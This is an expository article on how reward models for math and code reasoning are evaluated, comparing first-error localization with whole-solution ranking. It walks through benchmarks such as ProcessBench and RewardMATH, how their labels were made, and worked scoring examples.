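# Scoring reward models by first-error location or by ranking whole solutions

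## Step scores and the two questions asked of a reward model

A reward model scores another model's output. Developers of large language models use reward models to choose among several answers, to steer a search for an answer, and to train the language model itself. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that some papers call reward models verifiers or evaluators. In mathematics, the output is usually a solution written as a sequence of short steps, one to a line or paragraph, with the answer in the last step.

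Researchers test these reward models in two ways. First-error localization tests whether the reward model correctly identifies the first wrong step of a solution, or correctly indicates that there is none. Whole-solution discrimination tests whether it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. Both tests can use the same step scores, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other.

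### What reward models and critics output

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In the most common design, the model reads the problem $x$ and the steps up to and including step $t$. Its output, in the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, is

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})) \in (0,1)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other PRMs write a critique of the step first and then judge it. Their score is often the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" when the model answers whether the step is right.

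A score of 0.6 can mean different things in different PRMs because their training labels differ. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 individual steps, so their model's score estimates the chance that a particular step is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used labels that recorded whether all the steps so far were correct. Many later PRMs replace human labels with Monte Carlo labels, which come from sampling several continuations from a step and checking whether they reach the right final answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight continuations per step and, in one version, counted the step as correct if any of them succeeded. They point out that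 such labels measure how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained theirs to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and the only training signal was whether the final answer matched. An ORM's predictions can also help judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues took their ORM's prediction after every step and found that it agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, while the final-answer labels used to train it agreed with them 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to grade-school mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

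A critic model is a general language model prompted to read a solution and identify the first wrong step. In the benchmark *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the critic returns the position of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. This output fits the localization test directly. To rank solutions with a critic, a developer first has to turn its verdicts into scores.

### What the scores are for

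The oldest use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model samples N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and got roughly the same improvement as from a thirtyfold increase in model size. Best-of-N with a PRM requires an aggregation rule to turn the step scores into a single solution score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, reasoning that the product estimates the probability that every step is correct.

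PRMs can also score an unfinished solution, so they can guide a search that samples several possible next steps, keeps the best, and continues from it. In one such search, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates at each step and continued from the one with the highest PRM score, then trained the language model on the resulting solutions. They also used reward scores to decide when a system should decline to answer. When the system declined on 30% of problems, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

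Repair is a different use because it depends on knowing where the error is. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave language models the true location of the first mistake and let them rewrite the solution from there. The models fixed many wrong answers this way, although they were poor at finding the mistakes unaided.

### One problem, three solutions

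In an invented problem, a shop receives 6 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 50 pencils singly. It ties the rest into pairs and sells each pair for 3 dollars. How much money do the pairs bring in? The table gives three solutions, with an invented PRM score in brackets after each step.

| | Clean solution | Wrong-answer solution | Flawed right-answer solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 6 × 24 pencils | 144 (0.97) | 144 (0.96) | 134 (0.70) |
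| Step 2: subtract 50 | 94 (0.95) | 84 (0.62) | 94 (0.66) |
| Step 3: divide into pairs | 47 (0.94) | 42 (0.31) | 47 (0.90) |
| Step 4: multiply by 3 dollars | 141 (0.93) | 126 (0.24) | 141 (0.92) |
| True first error | none | step 2 | step 1 |
| First step scoring below 0.5 | none | step 3 | none |
| Product of step scores | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

In the middle column, the mistake is in step 2, where 144 − 50 should be 94. Steps 3 and 4 contain no new mistake, but they carry the wrong number forward.

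The first step the model flags depends on a threshold, the score below which a step counts as wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, step 2 passes at 0.62 and the first flag falls on step 3. Localization requires an exact match, so the model fails on this solution, even though its score dropped at step 2, where the first error is.

The incorrect solution's step scores multiply to 0.04 and the clean solution's to 0.81, so a best-of-2 choice between them returns the right answer. The incorrect solution's four step scores pass this ranking test even though they failed the first-error test.

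The two tests use different standards for a good solution, and the third column shows the difference. A clean solution has no wrong step, and a wrong-answer solution almost always has at least one. A flawed right-answer solution reaches the correct answer through at least one wrong step. The one here has two, 6 × 24 = 134 and 134 − 50 = 94, and the errors cancel. Checking only final answers groups this solution with the clean one, while checking steps groups it with the wrong-answer one. Between the second and third columns, the PRM would choose the third and get full credit because the answer, 141, is correct. On the localization test it would get no credit for the third column, because no step scores below 0.5 and the model therefore reports no error.

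When a real solution has a correct answer but flawed working, the flaw is often less clear-cut than two errors that cancel out. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The arithmetic and the answer of 12 are correct, but one step contains the words "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and the paper classes the working as incorrect. Such solutions are much more common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues report that, among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, errors appeared in 3.5% of those to the easier GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection.

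The choice of test affects which reward model a developer keeps, because the model that selects the most correct answers may not be the one that finds the most errors. It also affects what readers can conclude from a published score, since a reward model with a high best-of-N result may still miss faulty steps that then reach a student or a training set.

### From selecting answers to locating errors

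Best-of-N evaluation came first. Cobbe and colleagues judged their verifier by the share of problems solved when it selected one of 100 sampled solutions. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning and are therefore mislabeled in the verifier's training data.

A year later, Uesato and colleagues measured answer errors and reasoning errors separately, though in the solver and not the reward model. They reported how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often human annotators found a wrong step. A solver trained only to reach right answers and a solver trained to imitate human working had similar final-answer error, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the first solver's and 11.4% of the second's. The gap is rough, because the 19.8% could be anything from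 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object.

Lightman and colleagues then made best-of-N the explicit test for reward models. They held out 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each, and checked the final answer of whichever solution the reward model ranked highest. Their PRM reached 78.2%, beating both an ORM and a majority vote among the samples. This test is a slightly odd match for the training data. Most of the human labels came from a procedure that ended at the first wrong step, so the PRM had learned from error locations, but the headline result didn't test whether it could find them. The paper includes a pair of solutions in which the PRM marks the mistake correctly, but only as an illustration.

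Tests of error location developed separately, for general language models. Tyen and colleagues released 2,186 solutions to five kinds of reasoning task, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. They counted a model's answer as right only if it named the exact step containing the mistake or correctly reported that there was none. GPT-4, the best model of late 2023, got 52.87% right. They also used the models' answers to judge whole solutions, treating any reported mistake as a prediction that the final answer was wrong. GPT-4 usually did better at this than a rule that calls every solution wrong, but three of the other four models usually did not.

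A month later, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored both abilities on 2,999 solutions, counting those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning as incorrect. Each model first judged whether a solution was correct and then named the first error. The two scores could rank models differently. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen1.5-72B was better than the much smaller Phi-3 at judging solutions, with a correlation of 42.0 against 20.4 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but Phi-3 correctly named the first error in 32.9% of incorrect solutions, against 19.1% for Qwen1.5-72B. I would not take this as evidence that Phi-3 is especially good at finding mistakes, since it accepted only 11.3% of the correct solutions.

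A model that flags an error in nearly every solution has more chances to locate the first error correctly, so later benchmarks also count how many error-free solutions a model accepts.

ProcessBench brought the two lines of work together in December 2024 by running PRMs and critic models through the same localization test on 3,400 solutions with expert labels. Zheng and colleagues objected that best-of-N doesn't show in detail how well a PRM judges steps, and that its result depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions. It depends on that model because all reward models get the same result when the N samples are all right or all wrong. On the new test, the open PRMs available at the time averaged between 26.6 and 42.1 out of 100, on a score that combines accuracy on flawed and on clean solutions. A PRM trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues averaged 56.5, and the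 critic o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 87.9.

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, observed that earlier PRM studies had relied mainly on best-of-N, and called for reporting a step-level score alongside it. Several papers from 2026 do so. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports both for the same set of reward models, using the product of step scores for some and the minimum for others. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score for its best-of-N runs, so the best-of-N test itself varies between papers. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report an average of 75.8 on ProcessBench for their 14-billion-parameter PRM, and they also test their method in guided search.

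Researchers also apply both tests to agents, language models that act through tools over many steps. The larger GPRM model found the earliest faulty step in 54.0% of failed agent runs, compared with 45.0% for the best GPT-4.1-based method in the comparison. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) combines step-level labels for tool-using agents with best-of-8 selection. Models it covers that are more accurate on steps also tend to be more accurate on whole runs, but the correlation is too loose for one figure to replace the other.

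## Choosing test solutions and labelling them

Both tests need solutions with trustworthy labels, but the labels for first-error localization cost much more. To rank whole solutions, a developer only needs to know which ones are correct, and a program can usually check that by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running unit tests on code. For first-error localization, someone who knows the subject has to read each solution and find the step where it first goes wrong.

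*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides first-error labels for 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three annotators read each solution, and each spent about 10 minutes on it and earned 2 dollars. In total, the labelling took roughly 1,800 hours and cost roughly 21,600 dollars, not counting the solutions that were discarded.

Automatic labels take little work to produce, but they contain mistakes too. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the math part of *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, they first sorted solutions by majority vote among the answers. They then checked every item by hand because software that extracts final answers is brittle. Unit tests can check for things the task description never mentioned, so a program can do everything the description asks and still fail. For this reason, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) removed 48 of the 412 failed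 coding-agent runs they inspected for *TrajAudit*.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The weaker models wrote no solutions for the two hardest sets.

The solutions then needed consistent steps. Models usually separate steps with a blank line, but some put one after almost every sentence and others wrote long paragraphs containing several pieces of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones without changing the text. It changed the text in under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Step boundaries affect the score because localization requires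 an exact match. The model being tested has fewer wrong positions to choose from in a solution with four long steps than in the same solution cut into twelve.

Next they used the same language model to check final answers. They then sampled 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other three sets.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. They looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They hesitated over competition problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but told them to still check every step. The labels are therefore based on information that a reward model normally doesn't have.

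Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall. Under 1% were discarded because the final answer was wrong but the experts found no error, which happened mostly on Olympiad-level problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
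|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions kept | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Clean solutions kept | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| First three experts agreed (flawed) | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed (clean) | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Right-answer solutions found flawed | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because the experts have to name the same step, while on a clean solution they only have to find nothing wrong. The agreement rates also leave out the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of the solutions they read. Experts in a 2026 physics study also had low agreement on the exact step, so the problem isn't unique to mathematics.

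Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also means that a high score on ProcessBench shows only that a model can find errors experts agree about. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly hard problems, and that some labels for Olympiad-level problems are probably still wrong. Many solutions also go wrong within the first few steps, so a model that tends to flag early steps will locate some first errors by luck.

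Sun and colleagues discarded only about 15%, but their rule was more lenient. Two matching answers out of three were enough, and annotators could read each other's reasons and change their minds over two rounds. So the lower figure doesn't mean that first errors in science and logic are easier to agree on.

The choice of problems matters at least as much as the labeling rule. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM trained on mathematics, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but averages 37.4 across the nine subjects of LSR-Ben, although both benchmarks use the same kind of first-error test.

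### Why annotators stop at the first error

After a mistake, readers can often disagree about whether a later step is right. In the pencil problem, the wrong-answer solution correctly halves its mistaken 84 to get 42 pairs. One careful reader would pass this step because it adds no new mistake, and another would fail it because 42 is the wrong number of pairs. Zheng and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking only for the earliest error, as do Sun and colleagues.

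Annotators can label the later steps if they have a detailed enough rule, such as the one in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. A later step counts as correct if it only restates or organizes what came before, and as incorrect if it treats the earlier error as a fact and uses it to advance the argument. For example, if a solution wrongly claims that a dog barks in the recording, a later step that picks an answer because of the bark is also incorrect and gets the same error type as the original claim. By this rule, both remaining steps of the pencil solution would be incorrect.

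Labelling every step records more information, including whether a solution makes a second, unrelated mistake. It also takes longer, because the annotator must decide whether each later step depends on the first error.

"First error" has more than one definition. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *MR-Ben*, a first-error benchmark that covers seven subjects, and told annotators to look for the first incorrect step that makes the correct result unreachable. That wording doesn't fit solutions that contain an error but still reach the correct result, which the annotators also had to label. ProcessBench's definition depends only on what is wrong with the step, so it applies whether the final answer is right or wrong.

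One cheaper way to get error locations is to insert a mistake into a correct solution, so that the location is known from the start. Wu describes a benchmark of this kind, PRMBench, in which a language model writes the faulty steps and people verify them. However, inserted mistakes may not resemble the ones models make on their own. Another way is to have several language models label the solutions. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) does this to produce training data, and keeps only the steps where all the models agree on the error's location. A test set built this way would lean toward errors that language models already find easily.

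### How often a right answer comes with a wrong step

In the last row of the ProcessBench table, the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed rises from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. The rise held for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was notably worse than the rest. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because experts disagreed more about flawed solutions than about clean ones, and discarding the solutions they disagreed on probably removed more of the flawed ones.

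On Omni-MATH, an expert reader would mark as incorrect about half of the solutions that an answer check marks as correct, which is enough to change a ranking based on final answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They checked model solutions to MATH-500, the set of 500 problems held out from MATH, and found the chance of a mismatch between answer and working to be "extremely low" for every model. They attribute this to math problems having so many possible answers that invalid reasoning rarely arrives at the right one.

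Easier problems explain only part of this gap. MATH-500 is easier than Omni-MATH, so the fairer comparison is with ProcessBench's MATH problems, which come from the same collection as MATH-500. Their figure is 18.8%, lower than the 51.8% for Omni-MATH but still far from "extremely low".

Stronger generators might explain more of the difference. ProcessBench's solutions come from open models of 2024, some of them very small, while Wang, Wang and colleagues used newer models. But the ProcessBench generators differed a lot in size and ability, and their rates of flawed working depended far more on the problem set than on the model. Better generators alone therefore seem unlikely to bring 18.8% close to zero, though none of the twelve generators was a modern reasoning model.

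The biggest difference between ProcessBench and the 2026 paper is probably the judge. ProcessBench used human experts who looked for any wrong step, including one that lacked justification. The 2026 paper used a language model, gemini-2.5-pro, to compare each solution with a reference solution. A judge that sees the right answer and a roughly familiar method can easily pass a solution with a small flaw in the middle.

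There is some evidence that language models miss such flaws. In LSR-Ben, the best model tested, Gemini-3.8-flash, failed to flag the true first error in 24.4% of flawed solutions and flagged a step too early in another 24.3%. It had no reference solutions to help it, so the comparison isn't exact. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked gemini-2.5-pro against human labels, but on critiques of chat responses, not math solutions. It matched the human label on 36 of 49 items when asked only whether a critique was sound, and on 45 of 49 when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

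Giving both judges the same right-answer solutions would settle the question. Until someone does that, 18.8% is the better-supported figure for MATH solutions by 2024 models, because several experts had to agree on each label. How often current models reach right answers through wrong steps is still unknown.

### Candidate sets for ranking

A ranking test needs a set of candidate solutions to each problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect. The simplest set is a pair. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used pairs in *RewardBench*, an early general benchmark for reward models. Its math part has 447 pairs, each with a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one by GPT-4. The reward model gets a pair right if it scores the correct solution higher, so guessing gets 50%.

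In these pairs, people leave out steps that seem obvious, while language models tend to spell them out. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the correct solutions in RewardBench's math pairs consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones. A reward model that gives shorter solutions higher scores could therefore do very well without checking any mathematics.

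*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2024) introduces RewardMATH to fix this. For each of its 483 problems, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution to read like a model's work, and other models supplied nine incorrect solutions. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

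*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of math models, lists scores on both benchmarks, some of which are shown in the table. The scores are for models of that time and are included here to show how much the candidate set can change a result.

| Reward model | RewardBench math (%) | RewardMATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4 | 17.2 |
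| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |

Beating nine solutions is harder than beating one, so some drop is inevitable. A rough calculation shows how much. ArmoRM wins 98.7% of the RewardBench pairs. If it beat each of nine independently drawn incorrect solutions at that rate, it would beat all nine on at least

$$0.987^9 \approx 0.89$$

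or 89% of problems, and on more than that if its losses were concentrated on a few problems. It actually managed 20.5%. Most of the drop must come from the candidates themselves, either because the style no longer gives the answer away or because the incorrect solutions are harder to spot.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* keeps the matched style but compares the correct solution with only one of the nine incorrect ones, drawn at random. This brings the accuracy of random guessing back to 50%.

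The style of the test solutions can also lower a reward model's benchmark score. Skywork's PRM has the lowest RewardBench score in the table but beats three of the others on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that human-written solutions lack the reasoning steps such a model relies on. A PRM that gives a low score to a correct but terse solution gets the pair wrong, even if it would judge a fully worked solution accurately.

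Kim and colleagues also tested which benchmark better predicts a language model's results after developers use a reward model to improve it. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with those results, while RewardBench scores hardly correlated with them. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, one of the top models on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench.

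Later sets also used several incorrect candidates. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues use one correct solution and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The math part has 183 items. Across all subjects, reward models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly because random guessing scores lower. *AceMath* doesn't fix the number of correct candidates. Eight language models each write eight solutions to a problem, and the test repeatedly draws eight of the 64 at random. This is closer to best-of-N in practice, where a developer can't arrange for exactly one sample to be correct.

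### What exists for code

Whole-solution labels are plentiful for code because tests can run on any program. RewardBench has 984 code pairs, 164 in each of six programming languages, and each pair contains a correct program and a buggy one. Both are code for the same task, so style should reveal less about which one is correct than it does in the math pairs.

First-error labels for code are scarce. MR-Ben has 238 coding solutions from three language models of early 2024, and it treats each line of code as a step. Two annotators labeled each solution, and a quality controller settled disagreements. The programs average 32.5 lines, with the first error around line 14. About 31% are correct, which leaves roughly 164 flawed programs for measuring error accuracy. With so few programs, the margin of error for a model that finds half of the errors is about plus or minus 8 percentage points.

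It can also be hard to assign a bug to a single line. If one function returns a list and another expects a number, a programmer could fix either function, so it isn't obvious which line is the first error. If the bug is a missing check, no existing line contains it.

LSR-Ben has 400 labeled solutions in computer science, but they answer multiple-choice questions, such as what a short Python expression evaluates to. The questions test reasoning about computing, and none of the solutions contains a program written to a specification.

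The newest set, RootSE by Wang, Xie and Huo, has 102 failed attempts by coding agents to fix or extend real software projects. Its labels mark the earliest decisive error, which is the first step that someone could replace to make the run succeed. This definition suits code better than "the first wrong line" because it depends on what would have changed the outcome. Annotators marked an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, so an agent can consider a wrong idea without penalty.

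The two annotators agreed well on which step to mark, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then tested 30 of the labels by correcting the marked step and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though as the researchers point out, it doesn't prove that each one was the only cause of failure.

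Labels of this quality required heavy filtering. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs and removed 88 for unclear task descriptions and 48 for unfair tests. They dropped another 262 because more than one test failed, which makes a single first error hard to identify. The remaining failures are therefore simpler than those a typical coding agent produces. RootSE also contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a model wrongly reports an error in one. The model being evaluated also sees the failing test and its error message, which a PRM guiding an agent during a run would not have.

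Running the program is a cheaper way to label one narrow kind of step. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a language model predicts the values of a program's variables at marked points, and the Python interpreter checks each prediction exactly. GPT-4o, judging the same kind of step without running the code, was right 72.6% of the time. Execution can't check the free-form reasoning between those points, such as how the model interprets the task or chooses an algorithm, so a person still has to find errors there.

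## Computing a first-error score

Once the solutions have labels, computing a PRM's first-error score takes five steps:

1. Run the PRM on the problem and solution, and record a score for every step.
2. Mark each step that scores below the threshold.
3. Take the earliest marked step as the PRM's answer. If there is no marked step, the answer is −1.
4. Compare the answer with the label, which is the position of the first error, or −1 for a clean solution. Only an exact match counts.
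5. Calculate the percentage of matches separately for flawed and clean solutions.

With step scores $r_t$ and threshold $\tau$, the PRM's answer is

$$\hat{j} = \begin{cases} \min\{t : r_t < \tau\} & \text{if any } r_t < \tau \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The percentage for flawed solutions is the error accuracy, and the percentage for clean solutions is the correct accuracy. Papers usually combine the two into a localization F1, their harmonic mean. The threshold affects both accuracies. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* sets it at 0.5, while Zheng and colleagues fitted it to data for two of their PRMs.

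ProcessBench counts steps from 0, so an error in the first step has the label 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the three pencil solutions give these results:

| | Clean solution | Wrong-answer solution | Flawed right-answer solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| PRM's answer | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Match | yes | no | no |

The PRM passes the only clean solution and locates neither error, so its correct accuracy is 100% and its error accuracy is 0%.

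Scores after the first flag don't affect the result, so the test also works for PRMs that define a wrong step differently. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the model scores each prefix (the solution up to a given step), and a prefix is wrong if it contains any error. A PRM that judges each step separately may disagree with this model about the steps after an error, but both should flag the same step first.

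Exact matching is demanding because the PRM has to accept every correct step before the error and then reject the wrong one. If a PRM labeled each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would locate an error in the fifth step $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time and accept every step of a correct nine-step solution $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ of the time. A real PRM's mistakes aren't independent, but first-error accuracy can still be well below single-step accuracy, as *AgentProcessBench* found for tool-using agents.

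### Other ways to use the scores

A threshold judges each step on its own. An alternative is to compare every possible position of the first error and pick the most likely one, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do with a language model that acts as a judge. If $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct, then

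$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t, \qquad P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t} r_t$$

For the wrong-answer pencil solution, this gives 0.36 for the second step, 0.41 for the third and 0.04 for no error. The third step has the highest value, so this method picks the same wrong step as the threshold. The two methods can also disagree. If a two-step solution has scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 flags the second step, but the error most likely starts at the first (0.40 against 0.36).

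To get these probabilities from an ordinary language model, Gadetsky and colleagues write a minus sign after the candidate step and a plus sign after each step before it. They then add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to those signs. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the judge's localization F1 ranges from 49.8 on GSM8K to 26.6 on Omni-MATH. These scores aren't strong, but the method has no threshold to tune.

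Another method uses the change in score from one step to the next. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies it to reward models trained without step labels. Ordinary models of this kind learn only from their score at the end of a response, so their earlier scores carry little information. When Nikulkov compared pairs of responses by their midpoint scores, the ordinary models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time, while guessing gives 50%. Adding training terms that pull each earlier score toward the final one raised this to as much as 88.9%.

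With these more informative scores, Nikulkov flags a step if the score falls by more than a cutoff. The fall is measured as a difference in raw scores, or as a difference or ratio after applying the sigmoid function, and Nikulkov picks the measure and cutoff that work best on GSM8K. In one example, a solution correctly reaches 2y = 2 and then states that y = 2. The score stays roughly level for the first two steps and drops sharply at the third, where the mistake is.

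This method would catch the first error that the threshold of 0.5 missed in the wrong-answer pencil solution. The solution's score falls from 0.96 to 0.62 at the second step, where the error occurs, so a rule that flags any fall of more than 0.2 would find it. The first step has no previous step to compare with, so Nikulkov uses the score at that step's first token (a word or piece of a word) as the starting point.

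On ProcessBench, Nikulkov's model has an average localization F1 of 44.9 when trained on mathematical data and 23.7 when trained on general human preferences. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is much larger and was trained with step labels, scores 78.3. Part of the difference may arise because Nikulkov's model estimates how good the finished response will be, so a wrong step that is unlikely to change the answer may lower the score only slightly.

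An evaluator can also compute a first-error score for an ORM by running it on one prefix at a time. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, splitting each N-step solution into N inputs. The ORM's average localization F1 was 38.9, higher than that of several PRMs from early 2025. But its correct accuracy on GSM8K was only 46.1%, so it flagged errors in more than half of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems. A likely reason is that an ORM is trained on finished solutions and gives low scores to unfinished ones, even when they contain no mistake.

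### Critics that name a step

Critic models need no threshold because their output directly identifies the first incorrect step. But a critic's output can vary between runs on the same solution, so the evaluator must decide how many outputs to collect and how to combine them.

Zheng and colleagues tested open models in two ways. In greedy decoding, the model writes one critique, always choosing the most likely next token. In majority voting, it writes eight critiques with some randomness, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The table shows the results for two models from 2024 on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

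| | Error accuracy (%) | Correct accuracy (%) | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, greedy | 58.6 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | 78.1 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, greedy | 45.3 | 91.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, eight votes | 46.3 | 93.1 | 61.8 |

Voting reverses the order of the two models. It raises the F1 of QwQ, a reasoning model, by about 22 points and that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, by about 1 point. Part of the gain may come from avoiding greedy decoding, because the eight critiques are random samples and the single critique is not.

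Some greedy critiques may also have ended without a usable number. The clearest sign is that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with greedy decoding on GSM8K, located none of the errors yet passed only 20.2% of the clean solutions. If it had flagged a step in the rest of the clean solutions, it would probably have flagged steps in the flawed ones too and located some errors by chance. With eight votes, it passed every clean solution.

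The main ProcessBench results use eight votes for open models but one answer each for GPT-4o and o1-mini, which makes comparisons between the two groups somewhat uneven. Eight votes also take about eight times as much compute.

Some newer PRMs work much like critics. Zhang and colleagues' GPRM writes an analysis of each step and ends it with a verdict of correct or incorrect, which a program extracts. GPRM checks the step's own logic, whether the step still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps use it reasonably. The last check requires a finished solution, so to use GPRM during a search, a developer first has to extend each candidate step into a complete solution.

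### Detecting an error and locating it

A model detects an error if it flags any step of a flawed solution, and locates the error only if it flags the first wrong step. It can also flag a step that is too early or too late, or miss the error entirely. Error accuracy is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model locates the error. A model with an error accuracy of 40% might flag nothing in the other 60% of flawed solutions, or it might flag the wrong step in all of them.

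Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. This gave 237 solutions with naturally occurring errors.

The label for each flawed solution is the earliest step that states something false. A model may try an approach and abandon it without penalty, unless it makes a false claim along the way. A missing justification isn't an error by itself, which makes the rule more lenient than ProcessBench's.

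Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a five-round debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. For the solutions labelled by both, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time, and on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice.

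The final labels divide the solutions into 130 clean ones, 83 with wrong answers and 24 with right answers but a false step. About 16% of the solutions with right answers were therefore flawed. Most of these flaws were minor. In 8 of the 24, the false claim was part of an abandoned attempt or the model later repaired it, and in 14 it didn't affect the requested result. The other two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

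Eight language models then read the complete solutions and reported whether there was an error and where it first occurred. Yeadon and colleagues measured detection with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages across the eight models were:

| | Without the reference answer | With the correct reference answer |
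|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Early flag | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Exact flag | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Late flag | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Without the reference answer, the models flagged about 62% of flawed solutions but located the error in only 26%, so they identified the right step in about 42% of the flawed solutions they flagged.

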